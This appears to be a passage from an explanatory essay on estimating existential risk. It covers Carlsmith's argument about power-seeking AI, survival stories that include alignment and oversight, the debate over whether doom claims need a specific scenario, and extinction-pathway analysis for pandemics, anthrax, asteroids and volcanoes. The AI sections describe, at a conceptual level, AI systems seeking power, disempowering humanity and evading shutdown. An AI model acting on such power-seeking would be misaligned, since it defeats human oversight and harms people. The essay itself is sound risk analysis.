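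| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability of at least 40 percent, but multiplying them gave only about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He presented both numbers as uncertain. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

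A reader who repeated the exercise now would probably give the first premise a higher probability. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work. But even certainty about the first premise would raise Carlsmith's original product only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, because the product still includes the probabilities of the other five premises.

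Carlsmith's 5 percent figure covers a single family of scenarios. He calls it a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and those in which a faulty system does fatal harm without seeking power. It is therefore wrong to quote his 5 percent as "the chance that AI kills everyone", both because it isn't the total risk from AI and because it is an estimate of disempowerment rather than extinction.

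### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might come through. They describe four ways:

- Scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI (technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it (cultural plateau).
- People build it, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment).
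- People build it, and can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity (oversight).

Each is a layer of protection, and one that holds is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is

*P*(doom) = (1 − *s₁*) × (1 − *s₂*) × (1 − *s₃*) × (1 − *s₄*)

where each *s* is the chance that a layer succeeds if the layers before it have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to four biased coins. Humanity tosses the second only if the first lands tails, and so on, and it is lost only if all four land tails. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

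| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Moderate disagreements about each layer's chance of success become a huge disagreement about the chance of destruction. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chance of survival. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99 percent and the pessimist puts it at 34 percent, so those estimates differ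 by a factor of only about three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. If a person thinks there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus will protect humanity, then extremely powerful AI has at least a 20 percent chance of appearing. That person can keep the risk below 5 percent only by believing that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75 percent of the time, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a strong commitment. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75 percent is too optimistic depends on evidence about alignment and oversight, which the calculation doesn't include. Their period of a few thousand years also makes the plateaus less plausible, because a ban would have to last that whole time.

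Cappelen and colleagues estimate something different from Carlsmith, whose estimate covers only the period to 2070. The outcomes also differ. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as failing to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers stay drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They count it as surviving if AI systems rule but leave people largely free in their private lives, though that outcome could well satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, which is about power.

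### How the arrangement changes the answer

Carlsmith's figure understates the total risk if he leaves out a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' figure overstates it if they leave out a way of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add an entry for "other survival stories", but they see no reason to think it would vindicate the strong optimist.

Cappelen and colleagues also hope to shift the burden of proof. People who hear a story of destruction tend to dismiss it as speculative. If they are asked instead how humanity will survive, they have to offer a story too, and it may be just as speculative. This is a fair point against anyone who dismisses doom without giving a reason, but it applies equally to anyone who dismisses survival without giving one, because the chances of doom and survival must add up to 100 percent and neither is the default.

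Support theory suggests that the framing will affect people's probability estimates as well as the argument. Someone who has just read about four ways of surviving would judge survival more likely than someone who has just read about four ways of dying, even if both know the same facts.

The arithmetic has a larger effect. If a person who knows nothing about AI answered "50 percent" to every question, Carlsmith's six premises would give a 1.6 percent chance of doom, and the four survival stories would give 6.25 percent. If the questions instead concerned four things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive, the same answers would give a 94 percent chance of doom. The result depends on how the question is divided, even when every answer is a seemingly neutral 50 percent.

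A related objection, which Carlsmith discusses, is that long chains of premises make estimates too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". It happens partly because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. A person who never goes above 90 percent can't reach more than about 53 percent with six premises, or 12 percent with 20, even if every premise is practically certain. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If AI systems had just caused a trillion dollars in damage by seeking power, we would have much more evidence about how well humanity can control them, and we would need to raise our estimate of the chance of something worse. People who overlook this multiply numbers that are too low. The estimate can also be too low because the conclusion may be true even if one of the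 premises is false.

Carlsmith accepts that all three can affect his estimate, but replies that a short argument can make it easy to overlook how many steps some outcomes really require. As a partial check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also tried versions framed around whether things will go well. He gives the exercise little weight because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept the answers consistent.

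The objection also applies to estimates based on the survival stories. These multiply the probabilities that each layer of protection fails, so each added layer lowers the estimated risk. If the layers tend to fail for the same reason, such as a race between companies that undermines both a ban and careful oversight, treating their failures as independent underestimates the danger.

It is sensible to estimate the whole directly, estimate it again from the parts, and look for the reason if the two estimates disagree. The direct estimate may have left out a step, or the numbers in the chain may be overcautious.

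### Whether a doom claim needs a specific scenario

Neither analysis depends on exactly how AI would defeat or kill people. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set the question aside, and Carlsmith lists possible means, from hacking to weapons, only as illustrations. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction, people argued publicly about whether a case for the risk needs to specify the method.

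Coxon admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," according to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit. He may be right about recruitment, but that would not make the arguments false.

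Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more serious objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN wire story by T.M. Brown. She said science requires claims to be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Brown that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are "handwaving". He thought them acceptable in casual debate, but said lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

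Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the details don't matter. He and others who share his view argue that an AI able to improve itself without human help would find methods beyond human imagination. He told Brown that he worries about "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes" because it could build its own weapons, or something better, from almost nothing. On this view, people can't be expected to name the method in advance, just as a weaker player can't be expected to foresee a stronger player's moves.

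The critics are right that a definite mechanism makes a claim easier to test. Physicists could settle the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because it concerned a particular physical process. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated in 1942 whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would carry it away, and found that they could not. They could not have done a calculation like this to test a claim that the bomb might end the world in some unforeseeable way.

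But a claim doesn't need a complete scenario to be testable. Researchers can examine whether AI systems seek power they weren't given, whether safety training removes that tendency, and whether people notice and correct it in time. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises cover these questions, and neither requires anyone to name a weapon. The final outcome is harder to test. Survival would refute a prediction that everyone will certainly be dead in ten years, but it would be little evidence against a 10 percent chance, because that estimate already made survival the likelier result. A claim that nobody can test yet lacks the support a test could give, but that doesn't make it improbable.

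Soares is right that one can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be almost certain that he will lose. He can be this confident because chess programs have beaten amateurs in a great many games, the program's aim is opposed to his, and chess leaves a lot of room for skill. Noughts and crosses leaves so little room for skill that a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

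The argument about AI needs support on the same three points. People have no record of contests with an AI far more capable than all of humanity. Researchers disagree about whether its goals would conflict with ours, which is the problem of alignment. Xing questions how much room there is for skill, arguing that the physical world limits what intelligence can do, since a laboratory process may fail if one step is out of order and the authorities control dangerous supplies. Soares's argument removes the need to name a weapon, but it still requires evidence that the AI would be capable enough, that it would be opposed to us, and that its abilities would be decisive outside a computer.

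Carlsmith takes a position between the two, warning against both confidently ruling out strategies that humans haven't thought of and assuming that an AI would have every ability that physics permits. He gives the fifth premise a probability of 40 percent because he thinks it far from certain that a system seeking power would win and keep it.

A specific scenario is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole danger. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. If a scenario has a 0.5 percent chance, the total risk is at least 0.5 percent. In two reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes in detail how AI might develop under different conditions. Each added detail makes the exact scenario less likely to come true, but may also make it more persuasive.

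Critics who refute such a story should ask how many other stories their objection also refutes. In the earlier example of ten scenarios with a shared first step, disproving one scenario lowers the total from 4.5 to 4.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shared step lowers it to 2.2 percent. Khlaaf also told Brown that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, which limits the ways an AI could reach the controls. That counts against scenarios in which AI seizes nuclear weapons, but not against other scenarios. Good evidence that people would always be able to switch off a dangerous system would count against nearly all the scenarios in which AI takes over.

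## Tracing the steps from a harmful event to extinction

Readers can check whether a single scenario that ends in extinction is complete. At least five things have to happen: the hazard occurs, the harm spreads worldwide, people fail to stop it, it reaches even the most isolated groups, and too few people remain to reproduce.

ÓhÉigeartaigh sets a similar standard for extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat. Many doom scenarios describe how the disaster starts and how fast it spreads, then assume extinction without explaining how it would follow.

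### Why each step needs its own evidence

Suppose a newly discovered virus kills 90 percent of the people who catch it. That figure doesn't show how many people would catch it. Suppose also that a strain of influenza reaches every country within months but kills only one in 5,000 of the people it infects. A virus as deadly as the first and as contagious as the second could kill billions, but evidence about two separate viruses isn't evidence that such a virus exists.

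Evidence for one step can count against another. A disease that kills within hours gives its victims little time to infect anyone, and an obvious disaster prompts a faster response than one that builds up unnoticed. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) points out that a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread further before people recognize the danger.

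Sometimes one step makes the next more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reason that anything able to kill 99.9999 percent of people must be able to reach almost everyone. But a disaster that killed half of humanity might have reached only the people who were easy to reach.

The hardest people to reach include submarine crews, people in disaster shelters and isolated peoples. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think we would have to be extraordinarily unlucky for a catastrophe to reach all of them by chance. They describe five ways it could still end in extinction:

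- It affects every place where people could live, as a deadly burst of gamma rays from space might.
- People carry it with them, as they would a disease that spreads long before symptoms appear.
- Somebody, or some machine, deliberately hunts down the survivors.
- It damages the environment so badly that the survivors can't support themselves.
- It removes an ability that humanity needs in the long run, and the survivors die out later, perhaps after thousands of years.

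If a story of extinction doesn't include any of these, it probably describes a global catastrophe with survivors.

### Three frameworks applied to an invented crop disease

Researchers have divided the route to catastrophe in several ways. To compare them, suppose a new fungus destroys wheat, rice and maize.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a catastrophic risk into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. One of its examples is an asteroid that people lack the technology to deflect. The impact raises a dust cloud that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply. For the fungus, the critical system is again food. Wind and grain shipments spread the spores, and the failure of prevention might be that nobody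 was monitoring crops for new diseases.

The spreading mechanism is essential because, as Avin and colleagues note, a regional crop failure alone falls far short of a global catastrophe. Their method also shows where different hazards follow the same route. An asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all dim the sun and cause mass starvation, so a food supply that could withstand years of darkness would help against all three. But the framework concerns disasters that threaten most people, so a scenario can include every part of it and still leave a large population alive.

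Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add the stage between global catastrophe and extinction. They describe three layers of defense: prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps humanity going if it does. The probability that a hazard causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

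Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that researchers often think of an existential risk as a single event with a definite path to disaster. They prefer a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is how much the hazard and that weakness meet. A major earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and has buildings or institutions that the earthquake could destabilize. The fungus is dangerous because humanity depends on a few grains (vulnerability) and grows them in places the spores can reach (exposure). If people ate a hundred different staple crops, the same fungus might be only a nuisance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a few hazards are so extreme that vulnerability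 and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made our region of space uninhabitable.

Vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units, so this formula is mainly useful for finding causes that a list of hazards omits. The product formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is easier to put numbers into. Here it is for the fungus, with *g* and *e* each split into two steps. All the percentages are invented.

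| Step | Part of the formula | Chance given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fungus appears this century and starts destroying crops | *c* | 10% | 10% |
| It spreads to every grain-growing region | *g* | 50% | 5% |
| Fungicides, resistant crops and other foods fail to prevent a worldwide famine | *g* | 40% | 2% |
| The famine and the disorder that follows ruin even groups that never relied on grain | *e* | 5% | 0.1% |
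| The last survivors die out | *e* | 20% | 0.02% |

So *c* is 10 percent, *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 1 percent. The chance of a global catastrophe is therefore 2 percent, or 1 in 50, and the chance of extinction is 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. A journalist who reported the 2 percent as the chance of extinction would be using a number from the analysis but exaggerating the risk of extinction a hundredfold.

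The evidence also gets weaker with each row. Scientists could estimate the early steps from past crop diseases and experiments on plants, but nobody has observed the last two. If *e* were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 500. Two experts who agree on the early steps could therefore still disagree tenfold about the chance of extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't considered how the layers affect each other. For example, a ban on shipping grain might slow the fungus but starve countries that import their food. The formula's *p* also covers only a particular period, such as the years to 2100, so an estimate of it would leave out an extinction that took a thousand years to unfold.

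### How many people a percentage leaves alive

A death rate of 99.99 percent sounds like extinction. In a world of 8.3 billion people, it leaves 830,000 alive.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | The population of Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | The population of New York City |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | The population of San Francisco |
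| 99.999% | 83,000 | The crowd in a very large stadium |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | A small town |
| 99.99999% | 830 | A village |

Each additional nine in the percentage of people killed, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, cuts the number of survivors to a tenth and is probably harder to cause than the one before. A catastrophe doesn't affect every place equally, so the people still alive after 99 percent have died are likely to be the hardest to reach. A model that applies the early death rate to the whole world doesn't account for this.

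Very high death rates have occurred on a continental scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans brought new diseases there. Millions of the survivors' descendants are alive today.

### Whether the survivors could carry on

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people who could keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. In a 2020 study of the aftermath of collapse, funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of men and women. She cites research finding that today's 10 million or so Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

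The history of those 350 people is good evidence about genes. But they lived among a much larger population, with farms and markets around them, so it is poor evidence that 350 people could survive alone. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues warn in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that the minimum viable population often depends on how many individuals it takes to cooperate effectively, and may be much higher than genetics alone would suggest.

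If 99.99 percent of people died, the survivors would number at least 830 times the genetic minimum, but they would be scattered, and many groups might be too small to last unless they joined others. Rodriguez calculates that if the survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She expects people to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and to signal with fires or radios. She leaves out seas and mountains and assumes that the groups want to meet. Fear of disease could keep them apart, though she doubts that thousands of groups would avoid each other for a generation.

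The chance that every group dies out depends on how many there are. If each group's fate is independent of the others', it is

*P*(extinction) = (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)

Rodriguez applies this to 800,000 survivors:

| How the survivors live | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
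| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Even someone who thinks each group of 1,000 is almost certainly doomed should expect at least one of the 800 to survive, provided that the groups' fates are independent. Rodriguez considers that assumption fairly safe for scattered groups but admits that any correlation makes extinction more likely than she estimates. For example, if there is a 5 percent chance of one more disaster that would kill every group, such as a long global winter, then the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent no matter how many groups there are, which is about 150 times the figure in the first row.

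The survivors would also need to feed themselves. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition, though well supplied and trained, died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. If the 830,000 survivors were a random sample of humanity, 100,000 to 200,000 of them would already know how to grow their own food. She expects leftover supplies to last for years, giving the others time to learn.

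She concludes that a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people, destroyed infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate would be "fairly unlikely" to lead directly to extinction. (One sentence in the body of her post has "fairly likely", evidently a slip, since it contradicts her summary and final judgment.) She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are informed guesses. She spent about an hour on the danger from droughts, storms and disease after such a collapse, and describes the whole study as a first step.

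Rodriguez asks only whether people would die out within about a generation. She doesn't consider a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation, so her result doesn't show whether civilization would recover. Many past societies collapsed permanently while people elsewhere carried on, but humanity has never had to recover from losing every industrial society at once. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that survivors might be unable to repeat the industrial revolution because we have already burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent loss an open and important question. The evidence that some people would survive a collapse is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they would rebuild.

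### A gallon of anthrax

In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, published in the New York Times in September 2026, Broad and Metz (2026) write that scientists have long known that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed, could end human life on earth". The words "if suitably distributed" replace the whole route from the anthrax to extinction. Broad and Metz use the sentence to support the claim that anthrax has "a reasonable chance at doing in humanity".

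The sentence appears to come from dividing a quantity of a poison or germ by the amount that could kill one person, which gives a number larger than the world's population. That number is a count of theoretical lethal doses, not a prediction of deaths. By the same reasoning, a country with 10 billion bullets could end humanity if it distributed them suitably.

The phrase "suitably distributed" covers every step after the attack begins. The anthrax would have to reach people in every inhabited place on Earth, including submarines and polar research stations, with very little wasted. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so an outbreak wouldn't grow as an influenza pandemic does, and the original gallon would have to cause every death. Doctors would have to fail to save people, although antibiotics can treat the disease if given early. Everyone who heard about the first deaths would have to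 be unable to protect themselves.

If "suitably" means "so that everyone receives and dies of a lethal dose", the sentence is true by definition. It gives no reason to believe that anyone could meet that condition, so it does not support "a reasonable chance".

Broad and Metz say deterrence is why this hasn't happened, since a state that used anthrax would face retaliation. Deterrence affects only *c*, the chance that someone carries out the attack. By leaving out *g* and *e*, the article implies that only fear of retaliation prevents a gallon of anthrax from causing extinction.

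The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test because deterrence didn't restrain it. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, but the successful attacks he describes were local and used nerve agents. Even if the cult had achieved its aim, more people would have survived than the genetic minimum. An anthrax attack on a city could kill a great many people, and governments have good reason to prepare for one. But that would be a local or national disaster, and the article doesn't connect it to human extinction.

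### Combined shocks and fragile systems

Some researchers think that tracing hazards one at a time misses much of the danger. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, Manheim observes that scenarios with a specific source get more attention than complex combinations of failures because they are easy to understand and picture. Liu and colleagues use the term "boring apocalypses" for slow, interlocking routes to disaster, and argue that blocking one route may barely reduce the overall risk if the others stay open.

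Kemp (2023), in a chapter on ecological crisis, makes a similar point about climate change, saying it can't easily be separated from the other pressures people put on the planet. He thinks it isn't sensible to ask the common question "Is climate change an existential threat?" One can still ask how much lower the total risk would be without climate change, as Ord did for war between great powers. The answer would include the harm climate change does by making other disasters more likely or harder to survive.

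Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example of how shocks combine. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another. Congestion there kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, and two collided on the runway. Someone who had studied terrorism and runway safety separately would probably have missed the connection.

Close links between systems can also turn a small failure into a large one. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which somebody ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Similarly, global trade can make up for a bad harvest in one country but can also spread a large disruption to every country. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related warning that risk estimates based on how long our ancestors survived natural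 hazards don't account for how those hazards would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization.

The invented fungus illustrates how much a combination can matter. Suppose the earlier figures assume that no other disaster is under way, and that there is a 5 percent chance that a major war has just wrecked the laboratories and ports needed to fight the fungus. The war would raise the chance that the response fails from 40 to 90 percent, and *e* from 1 to 5 percent. Once the fungus has started destroying crops, the chance of extinction is then 0.2 percent without the war and 2.25 percent with it, about eleven times as high. Because the war is unlikely, the overall chance of extinction rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 percent, but more than a third of the new total comes from a combination that separate studies of war and crop disease would have left out.

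This supports the critics' case against adding up estimates for single hazards and treating the sum as the total risk. The steps still work, since an analyst can trace a combined scenario just as well as a simple one. But ten hazards form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody will study them all. It makes more sense to look for weaknesses that many combinations share, such as dependence on a few crops.

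The critics' evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. Trade, electricity grids and air travel spread a failure among people who depend on them, which is a good reason to raise *g*. But extinction also requires the deaths of people who hardly depend on them. A herder who has never had electricity won't starve because the grid fails, but might die in a war or plague that follows. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that complete extinction "remains a high bar", but add that small, scattered populations could face new dangers after a collapse, so a catastrophe might eventually lead to extinction without making the whole Earth uninhabitable. Anyone who predicts that interlocking crises will end humanity needs to say what those dangers are and why no group would survive them.

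## Classifying asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Among asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, only a very large asteroid has a fairly clear route to extinction, and astronomers have already tracked nearly all asteroids of that size. The other hazards could kill millions or billions of people, but it is much harder to show how a worldwide disaster would go on to kill the last survivors. In his review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that natural hazards are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but he finds far more uncertainty about the dangers that people create.

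### What humanity's survival shows about natural hazards

*Homo sapiens* has lived through at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and diseases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that fact to set a limit on the chance that natural causes will wipe us out in any given year. A high yearly risk would have made such a long survival very unlikely. If the risk is *μ* every year, the chance of lasting *T* years is

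*P*(survival) = (1 − *μ*)^*T*

| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Track record | Chance of surviving that long | Same risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | About 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 10% | 1 in 870 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 10% | 1 in 8,700 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it almost certain that the yearly risk of extinction is below 1 in 14,000, because at that risk we would have been extremely unlikely to survive this long. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. All three numbers are upper limits, and the real risk could be a hundred times smaller, so 1 in 870,000 is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

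Bostrom and Cirkovic's warning about survivors applies here, because if humans had died out early, no one would be around to study the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to have affected their limits. The limits are consistent with how often other mammals die out, how long other human species lasted and how often mass extinctions occur. This agreement supports their view because we could have lived on a planet where other mammals died out much faster.

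Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that deep history provides little evidence about the danger of a global catastrophe. Foragers 50,000 years ago would have seen a solar storm as bright lights in the sky and carried on, but the same storm today could damage the power grids that billions of people rely on for water and food. Baum lists such "space weather", natural pandemics and asteroids among the natural hazards that could turn out to pose large risks, though he wants more research on each.

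The two positions are compatible, because one concerns extinction and the other includes the collapse of civilization. Baum's objection would show a risk of extinction only if the modern world's fragility outweighed its advantages, which include more than 8 billion people spread over every continent, with stored food and medicine that our ancestors lacked. Baum treats the relative importance of extinction and collapse as an open question.

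### Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions

The asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about ten kilometers across. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Ord thinks humanity might survive an impact of that size, but considers the risk of extinction high. Ord thinks the risk is lower for asteroids between one and ten kilometers across, but can't rule extinction out. Other researchers expect some people to survive even the largest of these impacts.

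Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometer across. Ord puts the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Extinction would be less likely than an impact.

The asteroid figure covers a century, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit for natural extinction, 1 in 870,000, covers a year. Over a century, their limit is 1 in 8,700, which is about 14 times the chance of a large impact. Comparing the figures without this conversion would make a large impact seem seven times as likely as their limit.

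Very large eruptions are more common than large impacts. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba's in Indonesia 74,000 years ago happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. That is a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century, and even the lowest value is twice the asteroid figure. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that Toba almost wiped out humanity, which some scientists once believed, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction.

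Flood basalts are enormous lava eruptions that last hundreds of thousands of years. They probably played a significant part in three of the five mass extinctions of the past 500 million years, each of which eliminated more than 75 percent of species. But they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years, and people would have many generations to adapt to one or move away from it.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Torino scale

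Most asteroids that make the news are far too small to threaten humanity. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. It is between 40 and 90 meters across, about the size of a large building. At the height of the alarm, WTTW (2025) reported that its chance of impact was the highest ever recorded for an asteroid more than 30 meters across.

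Astronomers rate asteroids from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. At level 0 the chance is effectively zero, and at level 3 there is at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction. The top three levels apply only to asteroids that will certainly hit. According to the broadcaster WOKV, an asteroid at level 8 could destroy a city, one at level 9 could devastate a region, and one at level 10 could "threaten the future of civilization as we know it", which is still less than extinction. No asteroid has gone above level 4, which Apophis reached briefly in 2004.

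The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent in late January 2025. That is the International Asteroid Warning Network's threshold for sending out a notification, according to its page *2024 YR4*. The chance peaked at 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.28 percent within two days, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. A few days later, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reported a chance of 0.004 percent and no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

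| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Just over 1% | 3 |
| February 18 | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 | 3 |
| February 20 | 0.28%, or about 1 in 360 | 1 |
| February 24 | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 | 0 |

The asteroid was on the same path throughout, and only astronomers' knowledge of it changed. Suppose early observations leave a line of possible positions 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, so the chance of a collision is about 1 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 32 widths with the Earth still on it, and the chance rises to about 3 percent. More observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

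Astronomers expected this. Smithsonian magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* reports that the planetary defense researcher Andy Rivkin predicted, while the odds were still rising, that they would go to zero rather than 100 percent. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* notes that asteroids rated level 3 are already expected to follow that pattern.

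News coverage of asteroid 2024 YR4 followed its changing impact probability. Gizmodo ran an early headline about NASA's "top Earth impact threat", though the article warned that such probabilities can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The Jerusalem Post later published *Asteroid 2024 YR4's impact risk increases to 3.1%, highest ever recorded*, and after the probability fell, FOX Weather published *Earth in the clear from Asteroid 2024 YR4 strike in 2032*. A reader could easily have mistaken the record probability for a record danger. Even at the peak, the asteroid had a 97 percent chance of missing, and a hit would have released about 7.7 megatons of energy, which could destroy a city but would not threaten humanity's survival.

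The asteroid's danger was also easy to understate. Astronomy reported a 0.28 percent chance of impact under a headline that called the odds "effectively zero". Yet The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* had pointed out that, of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids, only this one had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact. At 0.28 percent, or about 1 in 360, its chance was still above that level. A collision with the Moon remained possible until March 2026, when IAWN announced that James Webb Space Telescope data had ruled it out.

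Asteroids less than a kilometer across can also deserve attention. *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) proposed a policy threshold of 100 meters for global environmental effects. Baum chose a cautious threshold because there is little evidence on how societies would cope with a large impact. The threshold is useful for deciding which asteroids to guard against, but it isn't evidence that a 100-meter asteroid would cause a global catastrophe.

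### Natural and engineered pandemics

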